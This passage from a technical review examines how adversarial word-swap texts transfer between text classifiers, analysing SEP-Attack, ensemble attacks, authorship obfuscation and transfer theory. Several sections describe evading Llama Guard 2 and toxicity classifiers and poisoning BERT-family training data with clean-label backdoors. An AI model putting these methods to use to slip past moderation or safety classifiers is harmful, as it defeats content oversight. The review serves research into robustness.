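Transfer can also be uneven within one model family. *BERT-ATTACK* tested two sizes of BERT on IMDB. Texts altered to fool the larger model cut the smaller one's accuracy from 90.9% to 71%, while texts altered to fool the smaller model cut the larger one's from 98.2% to 86%.

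Small differences between attacks call for caution, because two tests of the same attack can differ by about as much. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) compares the particle swarm with a local search, which improves a single text step by step, using the same sememe-based swaps for both. On IMDB and SST-2, the local search's texts lowered accuracy by three to five points more than the particle swarm's did. But on the same datasets, the particle swarm's texts left accuracy four to five points higher in this paper's tests than in those by Zang and colleagues.

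The good transfer results in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* are also hard to interpret. Three of the four targets were near-copies of the substitute, which mislabelled 29% of the unaltered Yahoo! Answers questions. If the near-copies were no more accurate, many of their errors on the altered texts would have occurred without an attack.

Fraud's Bargain Attack can insert and remove words as well as swap them. In a test on texts labelled with six emotions, its altered texts transferred better than those of the other attacks tested, both from a BERT-family classifier to a small neural one and the other way.

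### Newer models

All of these results are from 2023 or earlier, and there still seems to be no transfer matrix for classifiers from 2025 or 2026. Liu and colleagues have newer results for word swaps, but they attack several substitute models at once. The other recent tests are small or involve different kinds of attack.

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* reports results for three versions of a short text about a company in financial trouble. In one, the wording is "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. short stability." BERT labelled all three versions positive. ELECTRA, a similar model, did too, but its confidence was only 50% to 53%. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, classified all three correctly.

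*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tests transfer to a large language model. It uses a gradient-based attack to alter texts against four toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, then runs the altered texts through Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that flags unsafe content. An altered text counts as a transfer only if Llama Guard labelled the original correctly.

On Jigsaw, a dataset of rude and offensive comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the texts transferred. This is poor evidence that Llama Guard is robust, because it flagged only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments before the attack. Its categories do not cover ordinary rudeness, so the attack had few correct answers on toxic comments to overturn. Llama Guard does cover hate speech about demographic groups, which ToxiGen contains. On that dataset, 8% to 15% of all texts and 31% to 42% of toxic texts transferred.

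*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found an asymmetry similar to the one in the matrix. In this study, the attacker poisons training data, using a substitute model to choose which examples to tamper with. Examples chosen with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT worked well against all three models, while those chosen with an LSTM generally worked less well against them, particularly on IMDB.

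*FlipJev* (2026) studies transfer between tasks within one model. A "typed decision model" can do many tasks because each input includes a question, such as whether a news text is about sports. The attack adds a suffix to the text instead of swapping words. The experiment took one suffix from each of nine datasets and tried it on 20 documents from each of the other eight. On one dataset, 20 Newsgroups, suffixes from the other datasets changed the answer for 45% of the documents on average. An attacker who finds a suffix for one application may therefore be able to reuse it on another that uses the same model. The experiment did not measure transfer to other models.

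### Preparing texts locally and finishing with queries

An attacker who can send the target some queries can keep working on a text that fails to transfer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) prepared each text on a local BiLSTM and finished the attack on BERT in *Textual Adversarial Attacking with Limited Queries*. They selected 1,000 texts per dataset that both models labelled correctly.

The method first uses sememe-based swaps to alter the text until the BiLSTM misclassifies it, and records which words changed. It then submits the altered text to BERT. If BERT still gives the right label, the attack continues from the altered text, trying other replacements for the words it has already changed before moving on to the rest. It also periodically trains the BiLSTM further on the altered texts and BERT's outputs for them, so that the BiLSTM resembles BERT more closely.

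The table shows the average number of queries to BERT per successful attack as each part is added.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack BERT directly | 838 | 181 |
| Try the local text first, and return to the original if it fails | 745 | 136 |
| Continue from the failed local text instead | 592 | 120 |
| Try the already changed words first | 489 | 99 |
| Also keep training the BiLSTM | 418 | 81 |

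The full method halves the number of queries on IMDB and cuts it slightly more on SST-2. The success rate barely changes, from 99.5% to 99.3% on IMDB and from 91.1% to 92.3% on SST-2.

Transfer alone would have been a weak attack, since only 11.1% of the local texts fooled BERT on IMDB and 25.0% on SST-2. Texts that transferred at once account for less than a quarter of the total saving on IMDB and nearly half on SST-2, where more texts transferred. Most of the saving on IMDB comes from texts that failed to transfer but still gave the attack a better starting point or showed which words to change. Further training of the BiLSTM raised the transfer rate only slightly, from 10.6% to 13.4% on IMDB.

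In the earlier particle swarm test by Zang and colleagues, BERT mislabelled 24.2% of the IMDB texts altered to fool a BiLSTM. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of swaps but got only 11.1%. A large part of the difference could be because they left out texts that BERT mislabelled before any swaps, which would be about 9% of a typical sample.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method needs the fewest queries on both datasets, but in their own SST-2 results it used 81 queries per success, while TextFooler used 58. However, TextFooler succeeded less often (77.9%, compared with 92.3%) and changed 27% of the words instead of 11%.

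In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020), the attacker does not have the target's training data but knows that the target uses GloVe, whose word vectors are public. The attacker submits a limited number of texts to the target and uses the outputs to train a "shadow model", which predicts how strongly each word pushes the target towards each label. Because the target receives every word as a GloVe vector, the shadow model can also make predictions for words that the attacker never submitted.

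The attacker then alters texts using the shadow model's predictions, without querying the target again, so altering more texts doesn't require more queries. Zhang and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs new queries for each text that fails to transfer. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews on average. The attacker aims for a particular wrong label, which is harder when there are more labels. On a set of newsgroup messages, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with six labels and 41% with twenty.

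## Experiments that attack several substitute models at once

An altered text that fools several different classifiers should have a better chance of fooling a classifier outside the group than a text that fools only one, because it is less likely to depend on a weakness that no other classifier has.

### TextFooler with several substitutes

Kwon and Lee (2022) adapted TextFooler to look for one altered film review that fools several substitute models at once, then tried that review on a different classifier (*Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*, *Computers & Security*, vol. 117).

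| Text made to fool | Success against the target |
|---|---|
| A word-based CNN | 19.01% |
| A word-based LSTM | 24.29% |
| BERT | 44.96% |
| Several models at once | 71.64% |

An attacker with three substitutes could also make a separate text with each and submit all three. If their successes were independent, at least one text would fool the target on about 66% of the reviews. Real successes overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. The single ensemble text succeeds more often than the three separate attempts combined.

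Part of the gain may come from extra editing. TextFooler normally stops as soon as its one model changes its prediction. Fooling several models usually takes more word swaps, and a text with more swaps may fool an unseen classifier more often, even if only one model guided them. An experiment could control for this by attacking BERT alone and continuing until it had changed as many words as the ensemble attack did.

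The abstract describes the target as "an unknown model" and the data as "a movie review dataset", which could be MR, with its 20-word texts, or IMDB, with texts ten times as long. The target's architecture also matters, because attacks built on the BERT substitute would transfer better to a model related to BERT.

The method did much worse when Liu and colleagues ran it with four substitutes as a baseline for SEP-Attack. It fooled BERT on 19.1% of MR reviews and 37.4% of IMDB reviews, and its best result on either dataset was 53.0%, against a CNN on IMDB. The edit limit could explain much of the difference on MR. Liu and colleagues allow changes to at most 15% of the words, but TextFooler changed 16.7% on average in its original tests on MR, where it had to fool only one BERT classifier.

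### Ways of combining the models

Attacks on an ensemble use different criteria for when the ensemble counts as fooled. Suppose that after a few word swaps in a positive review, three substitute models assign the label "positive" probabilities of 0.999, 0.20 and 0.20. The first model still classifies the review correctly with very high confidence, but the other two now misclassify it.

Yuan and colleagues average the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. With two labels, this is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, which here are 6.9, −1.4 and −1.4. The average is about 1.4, or a probability of 0.80, so the ensemble still labels the review positive. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.47, which changes the label to negative.

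Kwon and Lee's method would reject this text because one model still classifies it correctly. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* would accept it because its filter only requires an altered text to fool two of its four models.

When an attack averages the models' logits, one very confident model can outweigh several others, so the attack has to keep swapping words to fool the most robust model. Averaging probabilities instead limits each model's influence, so the attack can succeed by thoroughly fooling the easier models. This takes fewer swaps, but the resulting texts may not fool the most robust type of classifier.

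None of these methods requires the models to tokenise text in the same way. The attack swaps whole words, and each substitute model then tokenises the altered text in its own way and returns scores for the same set of labels.

### Choosing the members

Yuan and colleagues had 63 classifiers, which can form about 68 million groups of six. To find a good group, they used a genetic algorithm with a population of ensembles. The algorithm scores each ensemble's fitness, builds new ensembles from the classifiers in two good ones (crossover), and sometimes replaces one classifier with another (mutation).

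The fitness score uses the transfer rates between individual models. For each target, it takes the rate of the ensemble member that transfers best to it. It also takes the worst case over the attacks, so an ensemble scores well only if it works for both PWWS and the genetic attack. The best ensembles therefore contain at least one good substitute for every target.

The invented rates below show how this works. They are for the less successful attack, so they are the ones that count.

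| Substitute | Word-based LSTM | Character-based CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based CNN | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Word-based BiLSTM | 42% | 20% | 13% |
| Character-based LSTM | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| ALBERT | 35% | 30% | 40% |

The word-based CNN and BiLSTM are the two best substitutes for the word-based LSTM, but they make a poor pair across the three targets. Their best rates are 42%, 22% and 13%, an average of 26%, while the BiLSTM and ALBERT reach 42%, 30% and 40%, an average of 37%. Adding the character-based LSTM to the second pair raises the average to 41%. Adding the CNN as a fourth substitute changes none of the rates, because the group already has a better substitute for every target.

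Yuan and colleagues found that the gains diminish once an ensemble has more than six models. The example suggests that this is partly because another member adds little once an ensemble covers the main types of classifier. Another possible reason is that the attack averages the logits of all members, so each new one reduces the influence of the others, even though the fitness score can't fall when an ensemble gains a member. In an ensemble of four, ALBERT supplies only a quarter of the average, even if it is the only good substitute for BERT.

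The experiments also compared the algorithm's ensemble with one chosen by an expert. The algorithm has access to measured transfer rates to the eventual targets, but an expert who follows a general rule, such as mixing architectures and types of tokenisation, does not, and neither does an attacker who faces an unknown classifier.

According to Yuan and colleagues, texts from a well-chosen ensemble can fool "almost all existing models", though most of these texts may still fail against any one model. In their own tests, HAWR, which draws its rules from such an ensemble, fooled BERT on only a third of AG News texts.

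### Evidence from disguising authorship

A classifier can learn to identify a text's author from habits of style, such as how often the writer uses "that" or "by". Authorship obfuscation changes a text so that such a classifier names the wrong author. Obfuscation raises the same problem of transfer, because the writer does not know which classifier someone will use.

Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, used passages of about 500 words by 45 authors, in groups of five. They altered the passages with Mutant-X, a genetic algorithm that replaces words and consults an internal classifier after each round. They changed only the algorithm's internal classifier.

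One version used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the authors with flat boundaries. Another used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The third used ten linear SVMs that decide by majority vote, each trained on 30 random style features. Haroon and colleagues tested the altered passages on 11 target classifiers.

Three of these targets have the same type and features as one of the internal classifiers. One version of the attack had queried the SVM target itself, and that version fooled it on 93.7% of passages. The middle column of the table leaves out these three targets. METEOR, in the last column, measures similarity to the original passage on a scale from 0 to 1.

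| Internal classifier | Success, all 11 targets | Success, other 8 targets | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 18.3% | 12.3% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 21.7% | 19.4% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble of ten SVMs | 38.0% | 33.3% | 0.36 |

The ensemble was clearly ahead even on the other eight targets, four of which use different style features, but it also altered the passages more. Haroon and colleagues suspect that transferring to many classifiers requires larger changes. If so, some of the ensemble's lead comes from making the passages less similar to the originals.

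A random forest also combines many classifiers, but it did only slightly better than the single SVM. Haroon and colleagues attribute the ensemble's success to training each member on only some of the features. A classifier trained on all of them may rely mostly on a few, and the attack then changes only those. When each member uses only 30 features, the ensemble relies on many more, so the attack has to change more of them. How they divided the features mattered less. Grouping them by kind, such as letters or punctuation, gave 37.1%, and assigning the most informative ones to the first SVM, the next most informative to the second and so on gave 34.7%.

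They trained 40 ensembles with four levels of disagreement among their members and found that the more the members disagreed, the less well the altered passages transferred. They had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to disagreement making the ensemble less confident even when it is right. Mutant-X uses that confidence to judge whether a change has helped, so it makes worse choices. They think the problem may be specific to Mutant-X.

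Diversity among the substitutes may still help other attacks. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that emphasising the differences between substitutes, and learning how much weight to give each, improves attacks on image classifiers. These attacks use the models' gradients, so unlike Mutant-X they do not depend on a single confidence score.

### How SEP-Attack works

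SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, also relies on diversity, but it varies the substitutes' weights instead of the substitutes themselves. The experiments use five classifiers: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. One is the target and the other four form the ensemble.

An attacker who cannot query the target cannot find out which substitute resembles it most, so Liu and colleagues attack the ensemble several times with different weights. Putting a high weight on one substitute, such as the LSTM or RoBERTa, produces a text that may work if the target resembles that substitute.

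#### Picking the weights

The attack first generates many random weight vectors, each with four numbers between 0 and 1, one per substitute model. It then uses a determinantal point process to select a few vectors that differ from one another. This process is a rule for choosing random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. Physicists introduced it to describe particles that repel each other, and Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, used it to pick sentences for summaries without repetition.

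The rule treats each item as an arrow and gives each set of arrows a probability proportional to the square of the volume they span. For two arrows, the volume is the area of the parallelogram between them. With two substitutes, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) span an area of 0.80, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) point in nearly the same direction and span only 0.10. The first pair is therefore 64 times as likely as the second.

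If L is the matrix of products between all pairs of vectors, and L_Y is the part of it that belongs to the subset Y, the squared volume is the determinant of L_Y. Kulesza and Taskar give the probability of choosing Y as

P(Y) = det(L_Y) / det(L + I),

where I is the identity matrix. The denominator is the sum of det(L_Y) over all possible subsets, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Liu and colleagues print a different denominator. They write the random weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and give the probability of a subset E as

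P(E) = det(K_E) / det(K), with K = WWᵀ.

With four substitutes, W has four columns, so K has a rank of at most 4. With more than four weight vectors, the determinant of K is therefore zero and the formula divides by zero. With four or fewer, there is little to select from, and the results are still not probabilities. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 give a det(K) of 0.19, so the formula assigns each single vector a "probability" of 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The standard formula gives 1/3.19, or about 0.31.

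This mistake may not have affected the experiments, because the denominator is the same for every subset and so doesn't change which one is most likely. Liu and colleagues cite *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2017), which states only that the probability is proportional to det(L_Y). Its algorithm starts with the longest vector, then repeatedly adds the one that increases the volume most, and never computes the denominator. The experiments' results depend on SEP-Attack's code, which is public, rather than on the printed formula.

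The geometry limits the method in two ways. Vectors of four numbers span at most four dimensions, so any set of five has a determinant of zero. Four substitutes therefore allow at most four weight vectors, the number Liu and colleagues use. The process is also more likely to select long vectors, although length doesn't affect the attack. Doubling all four weights leaves the same swap with the best score. The longest vectors in a large random sample have four weights close to 1. If the attack selects vectors greedily, as Chen, Zhang and Zhou do, the first one will therefore be close to an equal weighting.

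#### Scoring a text

For each weight vector, SEP-Attack measures how firmly the ensemble still holds to the true label y:

δ(x) = Σₙ wₙ · (pₙ(y | x) − the highest pₙ of any other label).

The expression in brackets is the margin of substitute n. It is close to 1 when the model predicts the right label with high confidence, and negative when the prediction has switched to a wrong label. The attack searches for swaps that minimize δ.

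The next table shows invented margins after two possible swaps for "clever" in a film review.

| Swap | ALBERT | RoBERTa | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crafty | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| canny | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With the weights (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), δ is 1.27 for "crafty" and 0.67 for "canny", so the attack chooses "canny". With the weights (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8), δ is 0.15 for "crafty" and 1.02 for "canny", so it chooses "crafty" instead.

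Because a margin cannot go below −1, the attack can gain little more from a model once it is thoroughly fooled, and further swaps have to lower the other models' margins. An attack that lowered unbounded logits could keep gaining from a model it had already fooled.

#### Changing too many words, then restoring some

SEP-Attack ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and calculating δ. Liu and colleagues point out that such rankings are unreliable because deleting a word also changes the context of the others. They compensate by first changing more words than the limit allows.

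The attack goes down the ranking and replaces each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with the synonym that lowers δ most, until it has changed at least 20% of the words. It then tries putting each original word back and restores the one that leaves δ lowest, repeating this until at most 15% of the words are changed. It would change nine words and restore three in a 43-word news story, and change 43 words and restore 11 in a 215-word review.

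A word that seemed important at first can therefore drop out once the other swaps are in place, which TextFooler does not allow. SEP-Attack also doesn't check whether it has succeeded, so it keeps lowering δ until it has used its allowance, even if a few swaps would have been enough.

One of the ranking formulas appears to lack a minus sign. To exaggerate the differences in importance, Liu and colleagues multiply the values by 10 to the power of ⌈log₁₀(r)⌉, where r is the difference between the highest and lowest value and the brackets mean rounding up. If r is 0.05, the factor is 0.1, which shrinks the differences. With a minus sign in the exponent, it would be 10. The factor doesn't change a ranking from highest to lowest, so it matters only if the attack draws the order at random. The paper describes the step both ways.

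The attack runs the procedure ten times for each weight vector, starting each run from the text it has reached so far. With four weight vectors, this produces 40 candidate texts.

#### Choosing ten candidates

The attack submits only ten of the 40 candidates to the target. Liu and colleagues prefer candidates whose δ stays low after a small change in wording, rather than just the ten with the lowest δ. They worry that some low values depend on one exact combination of words. Such a text may exploit a peculiarity of the ensemble and fail on models outside it.

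To check this, the attack takes a candidate and replaces one of its swapped words with the closest synonym of the original word. It does this at several random positions, averages δ over the resulting neighbours with equal weights for all substitute models, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages. Image attacks use the same idea, assuming that texts or images in a "flat" region of low values transfer better than those at a sharp minimum.

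The number of neighbours sampled around each candidate is 2% of the text's length in words, rounded up, so a text of up to 50 words gets one neighbour and a 215-word review gets five. For most MR and AG News texts, the attack therefore evaluates the region around a candidate using only one neighbour.

### Results

Liu and colleagues tested SEP-Attack on 500 texts per dataset. They compared it with two other ensemble attacks and with six attacks that may query the target up to 100 times per text. The table gives success rates against BERT. Its second row shows the highest rate among the six query-based attacks on each dataset.

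| Attack | Submissions per text | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| Best query-based attack | 100 | 63.1% | 40.5% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Kwon and Lee's ensemble | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| HAWR | 10 | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

SEP-Attack has the highest success rate on every dataset. It does about as well against the other two targets, with success rates of 63.2% against the LSTM and 63.7% against the CNN on AG News, and at least 98.8% against both on IMDB. The LSTM result is notable because the LSTM, unlike BERT, has no closely related model in the ensemble. Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial services, defended classifiers and large language models, with lower success rates than against the ordinary BERT.

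The lead over the query-based attacks depends on text length: it is seven points on the short reviews of MR and 54 points on the long reviews of IMDB. Each attack is limited to 100 queries. One that ranks the words of a 20-word review by deleting them one at a time has about 80 queries left for trying synonyms, but on a long review it runs out of queries before the ranking is finished. The comparison on long texts therefore shows mainly that 100 queries are too few for these attacks. In its original tests, which did not have that limit, TextFooler fooled BERT on about 85% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

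SEP-Attack's 99.1% is even higher, which is surprising for an attack that gets no information from its target. But TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review, while SEP-Attack can change up to 32. TextFooler also rejects swaps that lower a sentence-similarity score too far, whereas SEP-Attack limits its swaps only by the synonym list, the part of speech and the share of changed words. Liu and colleagues report success rates but no measure of similarity or fluency, so their results do not show how much meaning the altered texts lose.

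### Which parts of SEP-Attack matter

Liu and colleagues attribute the results partly to diverse weights and partly to candidate selection. They tested each by removing it separately, with BERT as the target.

| Version | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 57.3% | 89.7% |
| No selection of candidates | 58.4% | 92.7% |
| Full attack | 58.8% | 99.1% |

The figure of 99.1% for Yelp is almost certainly an error. The main results and two further tests with the same settings all give 93.0% for this attack on Yelp. The main result for IMDB is 99.1%, so someone probably copied that number by mistake.

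If 93.0% is used instead, the determinantal point process adds 3.3 points on Yelp and 1.5 on AG News, and candidate selection adds 0.3 and 0.4. BERT labels 93% of AG News texts correctly, so the AG News rates come from about 465 texts, where 1.5 points is about seven texts and 0.4 points is about two. Both the weights and the neighbours involve random choices, and a second run could easily change the results by that much. Only the gain from the weights on Yelp, about 16 texts, is large enough to look like a real effect.

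The number of neighbours used in candidate selection also made little difference. As it rose from none to 30% of the text's length, the success rate stayed between 58.2% and 58.8% on AG News and between 92.7% and 93.0% on Yelp, with no clear trend. Flat regions may help altered texts to transfer, but the results from using neighbours to find them do not show this.

The first row of the table measures only the benefit of choosing the weights more carefully than at random. It does not show what happens without diversity, because random weights already differ from one another. An attack with equal weights throughout would show whether varying them helps at all, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

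Most of SEP-Attack's lead over the other ensemble attacks must come from something other than these two components. With random weights, it is still 35 points ahead of HAWR and 45 points ahead of Kwon and Lee's method on AG News.

One candidate is changing more words than the final limit allows and then restoring some. That limit is 15% in each case below, and only the share of words changed before restoration differs. The times are presumably per text.

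| Share changed before restoration | AG News | Time | Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 50.2% | 16 s | 86.7% | 207 s |
| 20% | 58.8% | 21 s | 93.0% | 245 s |
| 22.5% | 59.6% | 30 s | 94.2% | 289 s |

Going from 17.5% to 20% raises the success rate by 8.6 points on AG News and 6.3 on Yelp, compared with 1.5 and 3.3 points for the choice of weights. The final texts meet the same limit, so the gain comes from a better selection of swaps rather than more of them. Going above 20% helps much less. The table has no row for an attack that stops at 15% and restores nothing, so the total benefit could be larger than these differences.

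### Ten tries and a fully used edit limit

SEP-Attack's lead may come partly from its ten tries per text. Liu and colleagues also give the other ensemble attacks ten submissions, but they note that the TextFooler procedure in Kwon and Lee's method goes through a text only once, so that method may have only one version to submit.

The middle row of the next table shows how often each of SEP-Attack's texts would have to fool BERT to produce the attack's results if the ten tries were independent.

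| | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack, any of ten texts | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |
| Each text, if independent | 11.4% | 8.5% | 23.3% | 37.6% |
| Kwon and Lee's method | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |

In that case, a single text from SEP-Attack would be no better than one from Kwon and Lee's method, and on three datasets it would be worse. But real tries overlap in their successes, so each text probably does better than the middle row suggests, and the extra tries contribute less. Liu and colleagues also find that the attack remains effective with five submissions. Comparing the attacks' first submissions would show how much of the lead remains without the extra tries.

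How much of the edit limit an attack uses may matter as much. In Liu and colleagues' printed examples from MR, Yelp and IMDB, SEP-Attack changes as many words as the 15% limit allows (one of 8, three of 20 and seven of 48). An attack that stops when its ensemble changes the label will often change fewer words. This difference should be greatest on long texts, where the limit allows more changes, and SEP-Attack does have its highest success rates on Yelp and IMDB.

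The particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues transferred less well on long reviews than on short sentences. It stopped once it had fooled its one substitute, whereas SEP-Attack keeps changing words after that point. Length had the opposite effect on SEP-Attack's transfer, which fits the idea that continued editing improves transfer, although the attacks differ in many other respects.

Letting Kwon and Lee's method continue to the same 15% would test this directly. Haroon and colleagues ran a similar test with authorship. They suspected that stopping at the first success harms transfer, so they made Mutant-X complete all its rounds whichever internal classifier it used. On the eight targets unlike any of the three internal classifiers, the ensemble still beat the better of the other two by 14 points, so continued editing alone cannot explain its lead.

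## Explanations of why altered texts transfer

Researchers offer three main explanations for transfer. Classifiers trained on similar data may draw similar boundaries between the labels. They may also learn the same accidental associations between words and labels. Finally, an altered text may lie so far past one classifier's boundary that classifiers with slightly different boundaries also mislabel it. All three could be true at once. Much of the theory comes from work on images, so it needs checking against the text experiments.

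### Similar decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it gives one label from those it gives another. If two classifiers have nearly the same boundary, an altered text that crosses one probably crosses the other.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, plotted the decision boundaries of five ImageNet classifiers around a photograph of an anemone fish. They altered the photograph by varying amounts in two directions, one that quickly lowers the true label's score in the classifier VGG-16 and one chosen at random, and treated each combination as a point on a plane. The regions where the five classifiers still recognised the fish had very similar outlines.

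The map covers only one plane around one image. The same study found that the gradients of different classifiers are almost at right angles. Each classifier is therefore most sensitive to a different change, even though a large enough change in one direction can fool them all.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, moved handwritten digits in a straight line until a classifier's answer changed. They compared that distance with the gap between two classifiers' boundaries along the same line, and for most pairs the gap was smaller. In a test with two neural networks, the first network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the second's was 0.32 units from the first. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63 units. A change of about 2.3 units would still typically cross both boundaries, and the attack was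 allowed up to 5.

However, sharing training data leads to transfer only if the classifiers also learn similar features. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell images of threes from sevens, and over 60% of altered images transferred between them. They then added a signal to two central pixels, with opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A quadratic classifier can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear one cannot use the signal. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

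The text experiments only partly fit this explanation. Yuan and colleagues retrained a CNN with the same data and settings, and it still classified correctly a third of the texts that had fooled the first copy. Those texts must have depended on something that changed with the random start.

Transfer between text classifiers is also asymmetric. Texts altered to fool BERT-family models fool LSTMs about twice as often as the reverse. This could happen because a text can be closer to one model's boundary than to the other's. Suppose the LSTM's boundary is one unit from a text and BERT's is two units away in the same direction. A text altered just enough to fool BERT has already passed the LSTM's boundary, while one altered just enough to fool the LSTM is only halfway to BERT's. PWWS succeeds less often against BERT than against an LSTM, which suggests that BERT's boundary is further away. *TREND*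 (2020), a paper on robust ensembles, cites the argument that close boundaries cannot fully explain asymmetric transfer because the gap between two boundaries is the same in both directions, but this argument does not account for the text's distance from each boundary.

Researchers cannot measure such distances directly in text, because a word cannot be changed halfway from "clever" to "crafty". Tramèr and colleagues had the same difficulty with a malware dataset that describes Android apps by yes-or-no features. They measured distances using fractional values, which no real app can have.

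### A theory of ensemble attacks

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the target as a random draw from all the classifiers that training might produce. Let L_P(x) be the average loss of these classifiers on an altered input x, where a high loss means a bad prediction. The attacker can't compute L_P, and instead maximises L_E(x), the average loss of N substitutes. If x* is the permitted input with the highest L_P, the transferability error of x is

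TE(x) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x).

An error of zero means that no permitted input would do more damage on average. With labels of +1 and −1 and a squared loss, the error splits into

TE(x) = L_P(x*) − (f̄(x) − y)² − Var f(x),

where f̄(x) is the classifiers' average prediction and Var f(x) is the variance of their predictions. Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity. Raising either one lowers the error if the other stays the same.

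The theory measures transfer by average loss, and a higher average loss does not always mean more mistakes. Suppose the true label is +1 and there are only two possible targets. One altered text makes both predict −0.2. Its vulnerability is (−0.2 − 1)² = 1.44 and its diversity is 0, so the average loss is 1.44. Another text makes them predict −1 and +0.6. The average prediction is also −0.2, but the diversity is 0.64, so the average loss rises to 2.08. The second text transfers better by this measure, although it fools only one target and the first fools both.

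The two terms also describe the possible targets, not the substitutes that the attacker happens to own. Advice on choosing substitutes comes from a second result, an upper limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TE(x) ≤ 4R_N + √[(18γβ²/N) · ln(2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ)].

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). H measures how strongly the substitutes depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent. R_N measures how easily an input can single out some of the substitutes. To calculate it, one gives each substitute a random plus or minus sign and looks for an input with a high loss on the plus models and a low loss on the minus models. If such inputs exist for most assignments of signs, an attacker can raise the average loss by exploiting the weaknesses of individual models.

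Using more substitutes, making them less dependent on each other and, if they overfit, using simpler models all tighten the limit. But it is far too loose to predict a transfer rate. With a maximum loss of 1, independent substitutes, α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 6.5 for four substitutes, although the error cannot exceed 1. It takes 171 independent substitutes to bring the square root below 1.

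The proof makes several assumptions, and text attacks do not meet all of them:

- The permitted inputs form a ball around the original. Text has no such ball, but this matters little, because the central argument works equally well for a finite list of permitted texts.
- The attack finds the permitted input with the highest L_E. Greedy and genetic searches seldom can, because there are too many combinations of swaps. If the search falls short of the maximum by s, the limit on the error grows by s. For an attack that stops at its first success, s may be large.
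- The target comes from the same distribution as the substitutes. Yao and colleagues extend the result to different architectures by treating all accurate classifiers as one distribution. But an experiment that deliberately keeps the target's architecture out of the ensemble breaks this assumption.

The formula that splits the error into vulnerability and diversity holds without any of the three, because it is simple algebra for any given input. A separate formula shows that R_N shrinks as models are added, but it covers only plain feed-forward networks, not LSTMs or BERT.

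Yao and colleagues tested the theory on small image datasets with 54 substitutes and a larger network as the target. Success rose as they attacked more substitutes at once, up to 18. In one set of tests the variance was only about a tenth of the loss, and in another it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability on one dataset. Diversity therefore contributed little directly. Vulnerability and diversity also conflict at the extreme, because classifiers don't disagree about a text that thoroughly fools all of them.

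Results on diversity are also mixed for text. Choosing SEP-Attack's weights for diversity added only a few points. In Haroon and colleagues' authorship experiments, ensembles whose members disagreed more produced texts that transferred less well.

### Shared word–label associations

Classifiers may also share weaknesses because they have learned the same coincidental patterns from the training data. If "web" appears mostly in positive film reviews and "network" mostly in negative ones, many classifiers may treat the two words as evidence of sentiment. Swapping one for the other should then affect all of these classifiers.

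Yuan and colleagues tested this by turning ensemble attacks into fixed replacement rules, which they call HAWR. A rule consists of a true label y, a word w and a synonym ŵ. To score a rule, their program finds every training text x with label y that contains w, makes the swap to get x̂, and measures how the ensemble's scores change. The rule's salience is the average, over all these texts, of

[g_y(x) − g_y(x̂)] + Σ_{z≠y} [g_z(x̂) − g_z(x)],

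where g_z is the ensemble's score (logit) for label z. The first bracket is the fall in the true label's score, and the sum is the total rise in the scores of the other labels.

Suppose swapping "brilliant" for "brainy" in a positive review lowers the positive score from 3.0 to 1.8 and raises the negative score from −1.0 to 0.1. The swap contributes 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3. If it contributes 0.5 in the only other review that contains "brilliant", the rule's salience is the average of the two, 1.4.

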